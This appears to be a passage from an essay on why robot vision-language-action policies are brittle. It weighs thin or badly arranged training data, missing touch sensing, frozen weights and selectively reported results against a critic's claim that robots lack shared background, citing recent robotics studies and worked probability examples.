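The explanations in the first and last rows are hard to tell apart using the data column. When Fei and colleagues added recordings with moved cameras to the training data, their model improved greatly with moved cameras and only slightly from new starting poses, as both explanations predict. Training on more and more kinds of variation would distinguish the two explanations if it began to help with kinds missing from the training data.

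### More data, or better-arranged data

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that the arrangement of the data matters more than the amount. Large robot collections combine many smaller sets, each with its own room, cameras and tasks, so the view can reveal which task is due. Take two sets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and in which task and viewpoint vary independently. Their measure of how strongly viewpoint and task go together in the combined data is

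I = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and I is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and I falls to 1/3. The formula does not include the number of demonstrations.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a physical arm. They trained π₀ on one task seen from one camera and a second task seen from another. When they swapped the cameras, the model succeeded only 20 percent of the time and often performed the task paired with that view in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, and success on the original two tasks with the cameras swapped rose to 75 percent. However, in a simulated test, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten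 while giving each task a viewpoint of its own reduced success in new combinations to zero.

Other results also favor well-chosen data. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that increasing the variety of scenes was the most reliable way to improve generalization when the amount of data was fixed. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), recordings aimed at a model's known weaknesses improved its robustness to combined changes more than a larger set of recordings that each changed one thing.

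Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) report a result in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* that is harder to explain by thin data. They trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to pick up whichever of five objects an instruction named. It succeeded in 90 percent of simulated trials when each object stayed within a few centimeters of its usual place, but in only 2 percent when the objects could be anywhere on the table. When objects could be anywhere, location gave no clue to which object was which, in training or in testing, so the data were well arranged by Xing and colleagues' standard. With 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000, the success rate was still only 1 percent.

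Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the model mainly struggles to connect the instruction to the right object. That can't be the only problem, because the model succeeded only 15 percent of the time when there was just one object on the table. Training may also have been too short for the extra data to help. The default training used 30,000 batches of 128 examples, or 3.84 million examples, while the larger dataset contained about 5 million recorded moments, so training would not have covered all of it even once. The experiment is therefore evidence against simply collecting more demonstrations, but weaker evidence against collecting more and training for longer.

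### Adding touch

Touch helps most when the cameras can't see what matters. In *TacVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted one finger of a physical arm with 120 pressure sensors and had the arm take objects out of a box. Using only its cameras, π₀.₅ succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, often lifting its hand without grasping anything. With touch, the model succeeded in 14. When a person put the object back in the box during the lift, the robot with touch returned and grasped it again, but the robot without touch did not recover. *TacVLA* gives no success rate for this test, but a critic should want to see this kind of recovery.

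Some of the failure that looked like a lack of responsiveness therefore came from a lack of information. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) describes a similar effect with a general-purpose language model, which completed a simulated insertion task in 99 percent of trials with touch and 31 percent without. The model tried other angles when it had touch, but kept trying from nearly the same position when it didn't.

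But a robot can have a sensor and make little use of it. *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction* (2026) tested touch input and training to predict changes in touch, separately and together. The controller succeeded 42.7 percent of the time with vision alone and 33.7 percent with touch input added. Adding only the training left success almost unchanged, at 42.3 percent. Adding both raised it to 59.0 percent.

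Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *TacInno* why adding touch sensing alone may not help. Much of what a touch sensor registers, such as the pressure when the fingers close, is predictable from the images and the robot's own movements, so training does little to make the controller use it. They trained a controller to predict only the remaining touch information, such as the first signs of a slipping grip. On four physical tasks, it succeeded in 70.5 percent of trials, compared with 47.5 percent for a version with touch but without this training and 51.5 percent for one without touch. In simulation, they replaced the touch readings with a constant signal meaning "no contact". Their controller's success rate at lifting a can fell from 88 percent to zero, while the four rival controllers lost at most 17 percent of their successes.

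In some tasks the controller needs a touch sensor only during training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that a vision-only controller trained to imitate one with touch succeeded in 77.5 percent of trials, compared with 79.5 percent for the controller with touch and 61.5 percent for an ordinary vision-only controller. The images must have contained most of the necessary information, but ordinary training had not taught the controller to use it. This favors training over missing sensors as the explanation for brittleness, at least where the cameras have a clear view.

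### Learning after deployment

There is less evidence on frozen weights. In *Juno* (2026), researchers had a physical arm make 40 attempts under altered conditions, trained its model further on the recordings, and then froze the model's weights again. The success rate rose from 40 to 65 percent with noisy images and from 55 to 70 percent under changing light.

These gains fit the frozen-weights explanation, but they also fit the thin-data one, because the robot's attempts supplied data from the new conditions. In simulation, the same procedure raised average success from 68.5 to 72.7 percent when nothing had changed, so part of the benefit may come from more practice. People also decided when the arm should collect data and when it should train. A better test would leave the robot running while conditions changed several times without warning. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*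 (2026) claims that no earlier adaptation method it reviews had shown a robot using its own failures to adapt step by step to unknown hardware changes.

### What the rivals leave for the critic

None of these experiments gave a robot concerns or a shared background, and it isn't clear how one could, so they do not test the critic's explanation directly. They still weaken the inference from brittleness to that explanation. Wet grass is weaker evidence of rain once we learn that the sprinkler was on. Similarly, a robot's failure to find an object in a dark box is little evidence that it lacks a shared background once we learn that a touch sensor would have let it succeed, though it may lack that background as well.

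The critic's explanation is more plausible for failures that remain after engineers have supplied the obvious data and sensors, especially failures that involve the purpose of a task, as when a robot clears away a cup that someone is still drinking from. More pressure sensors wouldn't prevent that mistake, but more data might, and the critic could then test the robot on a case that the new data did not cover. To make a real prediction, she would have to choose the cases, and say how many successes would change her mind, before seeing the results.

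### Chosen successes and chosen failures

All of these calculations assume that we know how someone came to report the result. A company that films a robot folding a shirt may have filmed it once or fifty times. If the robot succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a coper folds the shirt 80 percent of the time and a non-coper 10 percent. A success on the only attempt would raise the probability of coping from 50 to 89 percent. But if the company made 20 attempts and published the best one, even a non-coper would produce a good video 88 percent of the time, so the video would raise the probability only to 53 percent.

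The same arithmetic applies to a critic who tries 20 altered scenes and publishes the worst result. If a coper fails in 10 percent of scenes and a non-coper in 80 percent, a coper still has an 88 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 scenes. The published failure therefore lowers the probability of coping only from 50 to 47 percent. The company and the critic both report true results but leave out the number of attempts.

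Even openly reported results can be selective. Fei and colleagues used their first results to filter and balance the kinds of altered task in their final benchmark, then sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty by how well four models did on them. This helps in comparing models, but the benchmark's scores are not estimates of how often a robot would fail in a kitchen. The choice of test can also determine whether a controller looks brittle. SmolVLA averages 87.3 percent on the standard LIBERO tasks, but it almost never picked up the right object from a fully rearranged table.

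Choosing which results to report sometimes strengthens a finding. Emukpere and colleagues tried several settings for each model and reported the best, which favored the models, so the low scores on the rearranged table are unlikely to come from a poor choice among those settings. They also recommend reporting separately how often a robot grasps anything and how often it grasps the object it was told to. When they tested SmolVLA on familiar objects in places where it had not seen them before, it never ended a trial holding the right one, but it grasped something in 31 percent of trials. A success rate of zero alone would not distinguish a robot that can't grasp from one that grasps the wrong object, which are evidence of different faults.
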